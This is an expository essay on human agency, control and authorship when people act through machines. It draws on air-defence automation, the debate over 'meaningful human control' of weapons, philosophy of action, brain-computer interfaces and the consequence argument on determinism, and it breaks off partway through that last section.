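# Human agency at the human-machine interface: authorship, determinism and control

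## Operators, interfaces and the question of who acts

Human agency is the capacity to act for reasons and to bring things about by doing so. In much modern work, people exercise it through machines that do a large part of the job. An airline pilot sets a heading and the autopilot flies it. A soldier confirms a target that a computer has picked out, and an office worker hands her correspondence to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal. A person has a role in each case, but philosophers and engineers disagree about when that role is enough to make the resulting action that person's own.

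The operator is the person who uses, supervises or approves the work of a machine while it runs. The interface consists of the displays, controls and procedures through which she monitors the machine, changes its settings or overrides it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it the "physical nexus" between operator and machine. When the machine is far away, she perceives it almost entirely through the interface. It can be unclear who the author of an action is in high-autonomy systems, which select and carry out many of their steps without a human decision on each. A person is the author of an action, in the sense used here, when it counts as her own doing and she can be asked to answer for it.

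### From hand control to supervision

Air defence was largely automated within a few decades. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, begins with gun crews who found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. Long-range bombers and expensive missiles ended this practice from the mid-1950s, because commanders had to choose which unit should fire one or two missiles at which target. A later computer system, Missile Minder, recommended these pairings and could generate the commands itself. The Patriot missile system, which the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, moved some of the decision-making logic into the weapon. By then the crew's main work was managing an air battle that a computer largely conducted.

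Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named this kind of work supervisory control. His interest in it began with spaceflight. A signal to a distant craft can take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer it by hand, and part of the control has to be on board. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) addresses a similar problem for underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes the arrangement as two loops. The operator exchanges commands and reports with one computer, which passes instructions to others that run the physical process, so she controls the process only through the computers.

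Sheridan's later accounts give the supervisor five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. A pilot plans a route, teaches it to the flight computer by typing it in, monitors the flight, intervenes if the aircraft strays, and learns something for the next trip. (The 1984 list has a sixth function, discovering that the machine has failed or finished.) The functions form nested loops. Monitoring repeats from moment to moment, intervening usually leads back to teaching because a stopped machine needs a new goal, and learning informs the next plan.

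Much of this work therefore happens before the machine runs or after it has stopped. A person can shape what a machine does without being present, and being present does not guarantee any influence over it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the five functions to AI agents. These agents take so many steps that checking each one would defeat the purpose of using them, so the paper moves most of the supervisor's work to the instructions she gives beforehand.

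Engineers did not always choose the operator's tasks carefully. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed giving each task to whichever does it better, human or machine. By 1970 Alphonse Chapanis was arguing, in effect, for letting the machine do whatever it could. Hawley and colleagues object that this leaves people with the tasks that are too hard or too costly to automate, which together may not form a job anyone can understand. An operator with such a job has trouble understanding how her inputs produce results, and she needs that understanding when she has to step in. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes the more general point that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

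### Levels of automation and positions in the loop

Sheridan also broke with the habit of calling a system either manual or automatic. His scale of automation runs from 1 to 10:

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The whole task |
| 2–4 | Offers a full set of actions, a short list, or a single suggestion | Choosing and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Approval |
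| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the operator vetoes it in a limited time | A timed veto |
| 7–9 | Acts first, then reports: always, on request, or only when its own program calls for a report | Finding out afterwards, if at all |
| 10 | Acts on its own and ignores the operator | Nothing |

An operator who does nothing blocks the act at level 5 but permits it at level 6, the next level on the scale.

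A single number for a system's level of automation can also obscure differences between the stages of a task. Parasuraman and his co-authors divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A radar system may find and label every aircraft without human help but still wait for an operator to choose what to do about them. The operator bases that choice on the picture the system has put together.

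People who argue about policy mostly use three broader categories. A human *in the loop* must approve each act. A human *on the loop* can stop acts that the machine starts, and a human *off the loop* can do neither once the machine is running. The human is in the loop at level 5, on it at level 6 and off it at level 10. At levels 7 to 9, her position depends on whether she can still stop what the machine does next.

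Patriot operators can occupy either of the first two positions. In semi-automatic mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target and is therefore in the loop. In automatic mode, the system engages by itself while the operator watches, ready to take back control, and is therefore on the loop. Crews used automatic mode successfully against Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars. Patriot units also fired on their own side, particularly in the war that began in 2003, which Hawley and colleagues attribute to tracks that the system had misclassified. Operators can switch quickly between modes in either direction, so the same person can be in the loop and then on it within a single engagement.

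A car airbag illustrates the third position, "off the loop". A crash sensor fires the airbag within a few hundredths of a second, and the driver can neither approve nor cancel the firing. Engineers still chose the force at which the sensor reacts. Puscas observes that no system to date is wholly free of human control or supervision. The airbag fits her remark because "off the loop" describes only the driver while the device operates and doesn't cover the people who designed it.

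The three labels describe where a person stands in a procedure, but not whether she has the knowledge and time to use her position. A person can be in the loop, with her signature required for every act, and still make no difference to what happens. Here, "human presence" means having a place in the procedure, whether or not it makes such a difference.

### How "meaningful human control" entered the weapons debate

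Campaigners against autonomous weapons adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe what a human's mere presence does not provide. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. By 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. States set up a formal expert group on the subject, which began meeting in 2017. By 2022, according to Puscas, states broadly agreed that some human control over autonomous weapons must remain, but still disagreed about which capabilities to ban outright.

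Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 base the phrase on two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the April 2016 round of the talks. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts her, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

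Together, the premises rule out a weapon with nobody in charge and a weapon with somebody in charge in name only. They do not define how much a person must understand for pressing a button to count as control, or how far away in time and space that person may be. Roff and Moyes concede this. They write that the word "meaningful" serves mainly to show that the concept needs further definition, and they expect the choice of where to draw the line to be political as well as technical. The vagueness was useful to diplomats because governments that disagreed about a ban could discuss control under one heading. It also let governments endorse the phrase without committing themselves on any particular weapon.

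According to the paper, human control is greater when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome she seeks, the technology and the setting. Someone should act while that information is still current, with a chance to intervene in time afterwards, and identifiable people should have to account for the result. The demand for information about the setting is stricter than it looks, because an operator may understand her missile perfectly and still lack control if nobody has told her that an airline route crosses her sector.

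Roff and Moyes require timely intervention but allow it to come from "another system, process, or human", so an automatic cut-out would satisfy the requirement even if the operator did nothing. Later philosophers developed "meaningful human control" into a theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires that the outcome lead back to a person who understood the system and her responsibility for it.

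### Four questions that are easy to run together

According to the premise about the fire button, the person pressing it does not control the weapon, but she plainly still causes the launch. Whether she controls the weapon, whether she causes the launch, whether the launch is her action and whether she is responsible for it are separate questions.

The usual test of whether an operator caused an outcome is whether it would have happened if she had behaved differently. The test requires neither knowledge nor intention. An operator who faints and falls on the approval button causes the launch, and so does the technician who repaired the launcher that morning.

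To control an outcome, a person must be able to bring it into line with her aims, which takes both knowledge and a working means of influence. A driver sliding on ice still affects where the car goes by turning the wheel, but she has lost control of it. A person can also have control without using it, as a pilot does when she watches the autopilot hold an altitude that she could change at any time.

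Authorship is the question of whether an action was the operator's own, and knowing how much control she had does not settle it. A lifeguard who could break up a fight beside the pool and decides not to has some control over whether it goes on, but the punches are not hers. Someone who hits the bullseye by luck did throw the dart, though she had little control over where it landed. With an operator, it is also hard to say what the action was. "She pressed a button", "she approved a recommendation" and "she shot down an aircraft" may all describe the same half-second, and she might accept the first as her own doing but dispute the last.

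Responsibility includes blame, legal liability and the duty to give an explanation. People can be responsible for things they did not do, as a dog's owner is when the dog bites a neighbour. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets an AI agent to work is morally answerable for what it does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. If they are right, a person can owe an explanation for an act that she neither performed nor controlled at the time. A person may also be the author of a terrible act and deserve no blame for it, if she acted on false information that she had no reason to doubt.

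### The console case

In this invented case, an operator is sitting at an air-defence console when a new track appears on her screen, a symbol that moves across a map with its speed, height and heading printed beside it. The machine marks the track hostile, shows a confidence score of 92 per cent and recommends firing. She has eight seconds to approve or reject the recommendation. If she does nothing, the system does not fire, so the console works at level 5 and she is in the loop. She is trained and awake. She can see the label and the score but none of the evidence behind them. Her commanders wrote the rules on when to fire, and the manufacturer's engineers decided what counts as hostile. She approves, and the missile destroys the aircraft.

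Four features of the case can change while the rest stays as it is.

The first is time. In eight seconds she can read a label and press a button, but probably can't ring an air-traffic controller. She could check the track against civilian flight plans if she had ten minutes, but could do little more than react if she had one second.

Her information can also vary. The screen might show only the word "hostile", or it might add that the aircraft is descending fast and sending no identification signal. It might also show how often the machine has been wrong. Sheridan distinguishes knowledge, by which he means any definite representation of how things stand, from calibration, which is how well that representation matches the truth. The score of 92 per cent is definite, but unless she knows the machine's record, she cannot tell whether about 92 of every 100 tracks with that score turn out to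 be hostile.

Her options depend on how the designers wired the console. They could add a button that holds fire and requests a second opinion. They could also reverse the default by moving the console to level 6, so that the missile launches after eight seconds unless she rejects the recommendation. Her approval would then make almost no difference, since the missile would launch anyway. In a stranger variant, the reject button is disconnected and she does not know it.

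The last feature is who set the rules. The operator might have written the firing criteria herself that morning, or received them from a commander she can telephone. The definition of "hostile" might also come from a program that learned it from old radar recordings, in which case no person wrote it down.

A change to one feature can undo a change to another. If the designers add the evidence behind the label to the operator's screen, she has more information but also more to read. With the time limit still at eight seconds, she may end up with less control than the label alone gave her.

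## What makes an action the operator's own

If the aircraft in the console case had a crew, the operator killed them with the same press that approved the recommendation. Philosophers have proposed several tests of which of these things she did intentionally. Elizabeth Anscombe's test is based on the reasons a person can give for what she does, and Donald Davidson's on what causes her to do it. Harry Frankfurt asks whether she guides a movement while it is happening, and Michael Bratman asks how it fits into her plans.

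### One act under several descriptions

Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), describes a man pumping water into the tank of a house. Someone has poisoned the water, and the people inside will die of it. The man is moving his arm, working a pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. For Anscombe these are four descriptions of one action, which may be intentional under some descriptions and not under others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who meant to strike a man but did not mean to strike his father, although he did both with one blow.

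Anscombe's test for intentional action is the question "Why are you doing that?", asked to learn the person's reason. The question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully reply that they didn't know they were doing it. When it does apply, the answer is often a further description of the same act. For example, a man moves his arm to work the pump, and works the pump to fill the tank. Each later description gives an intention behind what the earlier ones describe.

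The console operator can answer in the same way. She pressed the button to approve the recommendation, approved it to engage the track, and engaged the track to stop a bomber from reaching her base. She acted intentionally under all these descriptions. It is harder to say whether she acted intentionally under the description "she killed the crew". If she took the track for an unmanned drone, she will reject the question "Why did you kill the crew?" because she didn't know anyone was aboard. If she fired in order to kill the pilots, she killed them intentionally. Or she may have known that a bomber carries a crew and given them no thought.

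Anscombe considers a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water to a house and says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his "job of pumping". His answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so by her criteria he does not poison the inhabitants intentionally. She also asks whether a person can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. Even if the man is sincere, he supplied water that he knew would kill. Likewise, an operator who says that she was only approving what the system recommended may have a narrower intention than her critics suppose, but she is no less responsible for what she approved.

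Anscombe also holds that a person knows what she is doing intentionally without having to observe it. Someone writing with her eyes shut knows what she is writing and looks at the page only to check that it is legible. Similarly, the operator knows without observation that she is pressing a button, but she learns from the screen that a missile has left its launcher. If the screen froze, she would be certain that "pressing a button" described her action but unsure whether "launching a missile" did.

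### Reasons as causes

A person can have a reason to do something and do it for a different reason. The operator may believe that the aircraft is hostile and also be tired of an alarm that will stop when she presses the button. Either could be her reason for pressing it. Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. The operator's later account is evidence of which reason caused hers, but she may be mistaken.

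Davidson kept Anscombe's point about descriptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an action is something a person does that is intentional under some description. Authorship therefore covers much that a person does unintentionally. Suppose the aircraft was an airliner and the operator believed it was a bomber. She did not kill the passengers intentionally, but killing them was still her action, because the same event was also an intentional press of a button.

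In "Agency" (1971) Davidson added that people never do more than move their bodies, and that the rest is up to nature. The operator's only action is then moving her finger, and the effects of the missile's flight give others new ways to describe that action. On this view, the press remains hers however much the machine does afterwards. Automation affects which descriptions of the press are true and which of those she had in mind.

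### The right result by the wrong route

A person's reasons can cause exactly what she wanted without the result being her action. *Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) discusses Bob, who intends to shoot the sheriff. The intention makes him so nervous that his finger cramps on the trigger, and the bullet hits the sheriff. Bob's intention caused the shot, but the shot seems to be something that happened to him. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson himself raised the problem in "Freedom to Act" (1973), and doubted that anyone could spell out the right way for reasons to cause an action.

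He also described a deviant route that starts later. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which tramples the enemy to death. Unlike Bob, this man acted, because he fired the gun intentionally. But he did not kill his enemy intentionally, because the death came about so differently from the way he had in mind. The console's software normally operates at this later stage. If it goes wrong, the operator has still pressed the button, and only descriptions of her act that include its effects are in doubt.

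The amount of work a machine does is a poor guide to whether the route is deviant. A guided missile corrects its own course many times, but nobody calls the gunner's hit a fluke for that reason. In *Holistic Explanation* (1979), Christopher Peacocke suggested a better guide, roughly that what happens must be sensitive to the content of the intention. If the operator had selected track 13 instead of track 12, the missile would have gone to track 13, whereas Bob's cramp would have been the same whatever he had meant to hit.

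Suppose that her press crashes the program, and a fault during the restart launches a missile at the only track left in memory, which happens to be the one she approved. The missile destroys the aircraft she meant to destroy, but by a deviant causal route. Suppose instead that the software receives her approval and then assigns the missile to a different aircraft that it ranks as more dangerous. In that case, she did not engage track 12. Whether she intentionally engaged the other aircraft depends on whether she understood her approval to allow substitutions.

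In another variant, the software correctly labels track 12 as hostile, but only because it has learned that tracks from one radar station usually are. The operator's belief that the track is hostile is true by luck, but it leads to the launch in the normal way. The fault lies in the basis for the label, so she engages the track intentionally even though she was badly informed.

Peacocke's condition also shows how little of an operator's intention a single button can convey. An operator can decide whether to fire, but not which missile flies, when it turns or how close it passes to other aircraft. A thought experiment on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre illustrates the same problem. A man sends a brain-controlled robot out for groceries without thinking enough about how he has framed the goal, and it kills 40 people at the deli counter on its way to the food. He intentionally sent the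 robot shopping, and it did so, but the deaths resulted from the means, which he had left to the machine.

### Guidance while the act is under way

Causal accounts look for the mark of action in what came before the movement. Frankfurt, in "The Problem of Action" (1978), thought this was the wrong place to look. What matters, in a sentence quoted in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, is "whether or not the movements as they occur are under the person's guidance". Bob's cramp fails this test whatever caused it. So does the widening of a person's pupils in dim light. The movement serves a purpose and adjusts to circumstances, but a mechanism in the eye makes the adjustments and the person does not. (Fischer and Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for something else, namely acting from a mechanism that is one's own and responds to reasons.)

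A person can guide a movement without doing anything to it. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. Gravity moves the car, but the driver guides it because he is ready and able to intervene.

The operator at the console guides her finger, because she can pull it back at any moment. Whether she also guides the missile depends on the equipment. If the missile has a self-destruct command and she watches its flight with her hand near the switch, she is like Frankfurt's driver coasting downhill. So is a Patriot operator who watches the system in automatic mode, though she started none of the engagements. But if the missile has no such command, or the screen shows too little for her to know when to use it, she does not guide the missile after launch. Under Frankfurt's test, then, starting an engagement is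 neither necessary nor sufficient for guiding it.

Later writers extended Frankfurt's idea to habits and other actions that people perform without thinking. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that the versions proposed so far have problems and that Anscombe's approach does better. Readiness to intervene is hard to define without mentioning what the person has in mind. A sleeping driver also has the steering wheel within reach, and the difference seems to be that only Frankfurt's driver is doing something on purpose.

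### The place of an act in a plan

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans. A plan is usually incomplete when a person adopts it. It settles some matters, rules out conflicting options, and leaves her to work out the means as she goes. A person who intends something also monitors whether she is achieving it and changes her conduct if she is not.

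Bratman separates what people intend from what they only expect. A "terror bomber" kills children to break the enemy's morale. A "strategic bomber" destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill children in the school next door. If both learn that the children are about to leave, the terror bomber has to look for another way of reaching them, but the strategic bomber doesn't, because he expected their deaths without intending them.

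The same test can distinguish between two operators who both know that the aircraft has a crew. Suppose the crew parachute to safety just before the missile strikes. An operator who wanted to protect her base has succeeded, while one who wanted the crew dead has failed and might look for a way to try again. Only the second intended to kill them. Both intended to engage the track, because that was each operator's means to her goal.

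Plans also connect the eight seconds at the console with what came before. An operator who helped write the rules of engagement that morning, or studied and accepted them, is carrying out her own plan when she approves. Someone who has been told only to press the button when it lights up also has a plan, but a much smaller one, and "defending the base" may describe her commander's intention better than hers.

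### When software infers the intention

A brain–computer interface (BCI) lets a user control a device without moving a finger. It records her brain activity, and software translates the signals into commands for a cursor, a wheelchair or an artificial arm. An active BCI detects a mental task she deliberately performs, such as imagining moving her right hand. A reactive BCI shows her a series of flashing symbols and detects her brain's response to the one she is attending to. A passive BCI only monitors her, for example for lapses of attention.

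Steinert and colleagues argue that active and reactive BCIs can produce genuine actions, because the user performs a mental act intending to move the device, and her intention causes the movement in the right way. If the device is an arm, she moves it by imagining something, whereas other people simply reach. The output of a passive BCI is not her action, because no intention of hers brings it about. Davidson tied actions to bodily movements, but Steinert and colleagues point out that a causal theory doesn't have to.

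Criminal law is less flexible. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, defines an act as a bodily movement, so on a literal reading a person who injures someone through a BCI has not acted. Steinert and colleagues want lawmakers to close this gap, but warn that a rule covering every mental act with outside effects could make some private thoughts punishable.

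Steinert and colleagues also distinguish the power to start a movement (executory control), to shape it as it happens (guidance control, in a sense close to Frankfurt's) and to stop it (veto control). For a movement to be the user's action, she needs at least one of the first two. If she tells a wheelchair to drive to the bathroom, she starts the journey and the chair steers. If she gives a series of commands such as "right, right, right", she also has some guidance control, but this takes more effort. Engineers are also working on devices that predict what the user wants and begin without a command. These could be far more comfortable to use but might leave her with only a veto, and Steinert and colleagues doubt that being able to stop a movement is enough to make it hers.

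This conflicts with Frankfurt's treatment of the coasting driver, who does nothing except stand ready to intervene. The two positions are closer if what matters is whether the person is paying attention. Steinert and colleagues are thinking of unsupervised movements, such as the gestures people make in conversation. A user who watches a predicted movement, sees that it suits her and lets it continue is more like the driver, so their restriction seems too strict in her case.

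*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Johannes Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that falls between these cases. Electrodes on the scalp record the user's brain activity, and a decoder turns the signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. A second program, the "copilot", infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. With the copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times his unaided rate. He could also use the arm to move blocks to randomly chosen places, which he could not do without the copilot.

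It is natural to say that he moved the blocks, because he chose to begin and aimed at a particular block, and the copilot helped him do what he was already trying to do. Peacocke's condition is that the copilot's help must change when the user's aim changes, which explains why this description is right and when it would stop being right. A high hit rate shows that the device reaches assigned targets, but not that it would follow a user who switched halfway to a target the copilot rated unlikely. If it took her to the likelier target instead, the movement would look just as smooth but would not be her own action.

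### Misread thoughts

*When Thinking is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) compares two men who punch someone during an argument and then say that they did not mean to. Sam used his own arm, so hardly anyone will believe him. Bob used a robotic arm that he controls by vividly imagining movements. He may have decided to throw the punch, he may have only pictured it, or the software may have misread some other signal, and the punch would look the same to an observer in each case.

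Rainey and colleagues think this uncertainty will persist. A person can hold a plan for hours before she acts on it, and scientists don't know exactly what changes in her brain when she moves from planning to acting, so designers cannot make a device wait for that change. BCIs are also hard to master, can respond to involuntary brain states, and process signals in ways the user cannot follow, so Bob's control is always partial.

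Having only partial control of a device seems to reduce a user's responsibility for what it does. But the user knows that this control is partial, so using the device at all might look reckless. Rainey and colleagues resolve this by considering why the person uses it. Nina needs a brain-controlled wheelchair for her everyday life, while Rick uses one for fun. If each accidentally runs into a bystander, Rick deserves more blame because he had no need to take the risk. In other respects, Rainey and colleagues would treat movements made through a brain-computer interface as ordinary actions, perhaps as complicated tool use. Nina's need affects how much blame she deserves, but it doesn't settle whether a particular collision was her own action.

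Speech devices raise the question of authorship more directly. In *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*, Rainey (2022) describes a hypothetical device that turns imagined speech into sound. During a long conference talk, the user thinks "when will this end?" and the device says it aloud. In one version, the thought occurs to him involuntarily. In another, he thinks it deliberately, out of frustration, but means to keep it to himself. In both, the device works as designed and he doesn't intend to insult the presenter.

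Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, describes a similar problem in chess. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink brain implant, has played online by imagining where the cursor should go. Players consider several moves before choosing one, and if Arbaugh pictured a pawn going to d4 while preferring d3, a decoder might act on the picture. Mehta calls the result a voluntary but unintentional movement. She presents this as a possibility, not as something that happened to Arbaugh, and supports it with evidence that imagining a movement and intending it produce overlapping brain activity.

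The label fits Davidson's account better than Anscombe's. Arbaugh would be picturing the move intentionally, so on Davidson's generous rule the pawn's advance might count as his unintentional act. Anscombe would instead ask him why he played d4, and he would say that he was still thinking.

Rathkopf (2025), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, argues that one can decide whether a BCI user is to blame without first knowing whether the device decoded her intention correctly. He would judge her as people judge the users of ordinary complex tools. Others had already taken a similar view. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (2017), a literature review, cites writers who compare BCI users with drivers and dog owners, and a survey in which most BCI researchers held users responsible for what they did through their devices.

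There are good reasons to accept this view when the harm was accidental. A driver whose car pulls to the left is to blame if she knew about the fault and drove too fast, and we can say so without knowing exactly what the steering did. But the comparison doesn't seem to fit every question about Bob. If he decided to hit Alex and the arm carried out that decision, Bob assaulted him. If the arm moved because a passing mental image was decoded incorrectly, Bob may have been careless, which is a different and usually lesser fault. Whether the decoding was correct therefore bears on what Bob did, even when it doesn't settle whether he is to blame at all.

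### Two problems of moral luck

In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Miller develops the point with a case in which a device carries out a plan too soon. Terry and Barry each stand on a skyscraper with a business rival, Gary, and each decides to push Gary off some day if their dealings go badly. Terry soon feels ashamed and gives up the idea. Barry would have done the same, but a BCI controls his artificial arms. It mistakes his intention to act later for an intention to act now, and the arms push Gary to his death.

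Terry and Barry made the same choice, and the difference in outcome was beyond their control. Still, we may be tempted to blame Barry more, because he brought about a death. Philosophers call it moral luck when a person's blameworthiness depends on such factors. Everyone faces some moral luck, as when one of two reckless drivers happens to hit a pedestrian. Miller's first problem is that people who depend on BCIs would face an extra source of it, because their devices can turn a plan into an action.

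The second problem concerns punishment. Miller compares Barry with Jerry, who has to drive to work in a car that sometimes veers to the right and that he cannot afford to repair. One evening he kills a pedestrian. Jerry plausibly deserves punishment for involuntary manslaughter, since he could have foreseen the accident. Barry had learned in training that his device sometimes mistakes plans for commands, so if foreseeability is enough to justify punishing Jerry, it seems to justify punishing Barry too.

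Miller answers both problems by arguing that Barry is not to blame for the death. Blaming a person for an outcome is fair only if we could reasonably expect her to foresee and avoid it. Barry could have foreseen the death, but to do so reliably he would have had to inspect every passing plan in case the device acted on it. Using a BCI is already tiring. In one study that Miller cites, a participant doubted being able to use a spelling device for more than an hour at a time. Since nobody deserves punishment for something he is not to blame for, Miller's argument also resolves the second problem.

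One could reply that Barry need only watch for violent plans. Miller answers with a woman who means to submit a false tax return after replying to a text message, and another who means to try out her car's acceleration after lunch. Their devices act at once, so many more plans are dangerous than one might expect. This shows that a duty to monitor every wrongful intention would be unreasonable, but the duty might vary with what is at stake. A man at the edge of a roof who has just decided to kill the person beside him could be expected to notice that thought, even if nobody expects him to monitor his thoughts about tax. Barry is the hardest case for Miller's solution, and the two women are much easier to excuse.

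Miller does not think Barry should dismiss Gary's death. Barry may feel what Bernard Williams called agent-regret, the kind of distress felt by a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A bystander can regret the death, but cannot regret having caused it.

Barry's arms moved by a deviant causal route, so Miller doubts that the push was an action at all. The same problem could arise at a console if the operator marked a track as next in line while still deciding whether to fire, and the software treated the mark as approval. Her intention about that track would then cause the launch before she had decided to fire.

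### What the accounts require of an operator

Suppose an operator approves 200 recommendations in a shift and has never rejected one. She reads each prompt, presses the button and waits for the next.

On Anscombe's account, the operator engages a track intentionally only if she knows she is doing so and has a reason for it. If her honest answer to "Why?" goes no further than "to clear the prompt", she is intentionally clearing prompts, but the engagements are no more intentional than the poisoning is for Anscombe's indifferent pumper. Davidson requires that her reasons cause the press by a normal route. Wanting to clear the prompt is reason enough, so each press is her action, and each engagement is that same action under a description she may never have considered. For Bratman, the answer depends on what she has settled on. If she thought about the machine's record and adopted a policy of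 approving whatever it recommends, every engagement carries out her plan. If she just fell into the habit of approving, her plan may contain nothing about engaging aircraft.

Frankfurt would consider whether the operator is ready to refrain from pressing. She is physically able to, but an operator who no longer reads the screen is no more ready to intervene than a sleeping driver.

The accounts disagree most if the designers reverse the default, so that the missile launches unless she stops it, and she watches the clock run out without moving. She has made no movement that Davidson could redescribe as a launch. Steinert and colleagues would probably call her inaction an omission. On Frankfurt's account, the launch may be under her guidance, provided she was paying attention and could have stopped it.

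## Determinism, alternatives and the operator's veto

If a missile launches after eight seconds unless the operator objects, she can influence the launch only by vetoing it. When she does not veto it, it seems fair to blame her only if she could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) lists everyday excuses that rely on the same idea, such as "I had no choice" and "It was unavoidable". This idea is the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise.

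An operator who offers such an excuse could mean that the past fixes everything that happens, that the machine was bound to respond as it did, or that her button made no difference.

### Three ways for an outcome to be fixed

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann, 2025) quotes Peter van Inwagen's definition, on which a complete description of the world at any instant, combined with the laws, entails the complete description at any other.

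If determinism is true, the remote past settled everything that anyone does. That includes a railway signalman pulling a lever and watching the points move, and a missile operator clearing her two-hundredth prompt without reading it. Determinism applies equally to both, so it cannot explain why the signalman controls the points while the operator barely controls the missiles.

Engineers call a machine deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. A pocket calculator is deterministic in this sense whether or not the universe is.

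This kind of repeatability usually helps the operator. She can learn how the machine treats a slow, high-flying track, and investigators can rerun a failure until they find its cause. An AI agent built on a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to a sound plan one time and a bad one the next. But a repeatable machine may still be unpredictable to the operator. If a label depends on thousands of radar readings, she cannot predict it, even though the same readings would always produce the same label. Repeatability can also help an enemy, who may discover that aircraft on one flight path are always labelled "civilian".

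An outcome is inevitable for an operator if it will be the same whatever she does. Suppose a missile launches after eight seconds, and she has no influence over the launch because her reject button is disconnected. A technician could restore her influence by reconnecting the button, but nobody could restore it if the laws of nature had removed it. The launch may also be inevitable for her but not for a commander who can cut the power.

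Determinism does not make an outcome inevitable regardless of what people do. Ancient philosophers called the mistaken inference the idle argument: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover because you call the doctor. Similarly, if determinism is true and the operator approves a launch, the past led to the launch through her approval. If she had rejected the recommendation on a working console, the missile would not have launched.

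### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen thinks determinism would still leave the operator without a choice. His consequence argument is that nobody can change the remote past or the laws of nature, so nobody can change what follows from them.

Let N*p* mean "*p* is true, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". The argument uses two rules:

- **Alpha:** if *p* is necessarily true, then N*p*. Nobody has a choice about whether two and two make four.
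- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*), infer N*q*. If nobody has a choice about whether a storm comes tonight, or about whether a storm would close the airfield, then nobody has a choice about whether the airfield closes.

Beta is a transfer rule because it carries the lack of choice from one truth to another. Let L be all the laws of nature, and let P be the truth that the operator approves the launch at noon. P₀ is a complete description of the world at some time in the distant past. Sider, in *Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument*, suggests the age of the dinosaurs. The symbol □ means "necessarily", and the arrow means "if … then".

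| Step | In symbols | In words | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((P₀ & L) → P) | The past and the laws together guarantee that she approves | Determinism |
| 2 | □(P₀ → (L → P)) | Necessarily, given that past, she approves if the laws hold | Logic, from 1 |
| 3 | N(P₀ → (L → P)) | Nobody has a choice about that connection | Alpha, from 2 |
| 4 | N P₀ | Nobody has a choice about the distant past | Premise |
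| 5 | N(L → P) | Nobody has a choice about whether she approves if the laws hold | Beta, from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | N L | Nobody has a choice about the laws | Premise |
| 7 | N P | Nobody has a choice about her approving | Beta, from 5 and 6 |

P could be any truth, so if the argument works, determinism leaves nobody with a choice about anything. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* calls the two premises the fixity of the past and the fixity of the laws. Both are hard to deny, so much of the debate has concerned Beta. *When the Will is Free* quotes van Inwagen's view that "if one accepts Beta, one should be an incompatibilist". Incompatibilists about free will think determinism would rule it out, and most think it would also rule out moral responsibility.

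In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta was invalid as van Inwagen had first stated it. Together, Alpha and Beta imply that if nobody has a choice about *p* and nobody has a choice about *q*, then nobody has a choice about whether both are true. But suppose a woman could have tossed a coin and instead left it in her pocket. The coin didn't land heads or tails, and she could not have made it land heads or made it land tails. She still had a choice about whether it landed neither way, because tossing it would have made it land one way or the other.

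Something similar can happen at a console if the software picks one of two launchers at random. An operator who rejects a recommendation to fire could not have made either particular launcher fire, but she could have made one of them fire by approving. So she can have a choice about whether a machine acts even if she has none about the details of what it does.

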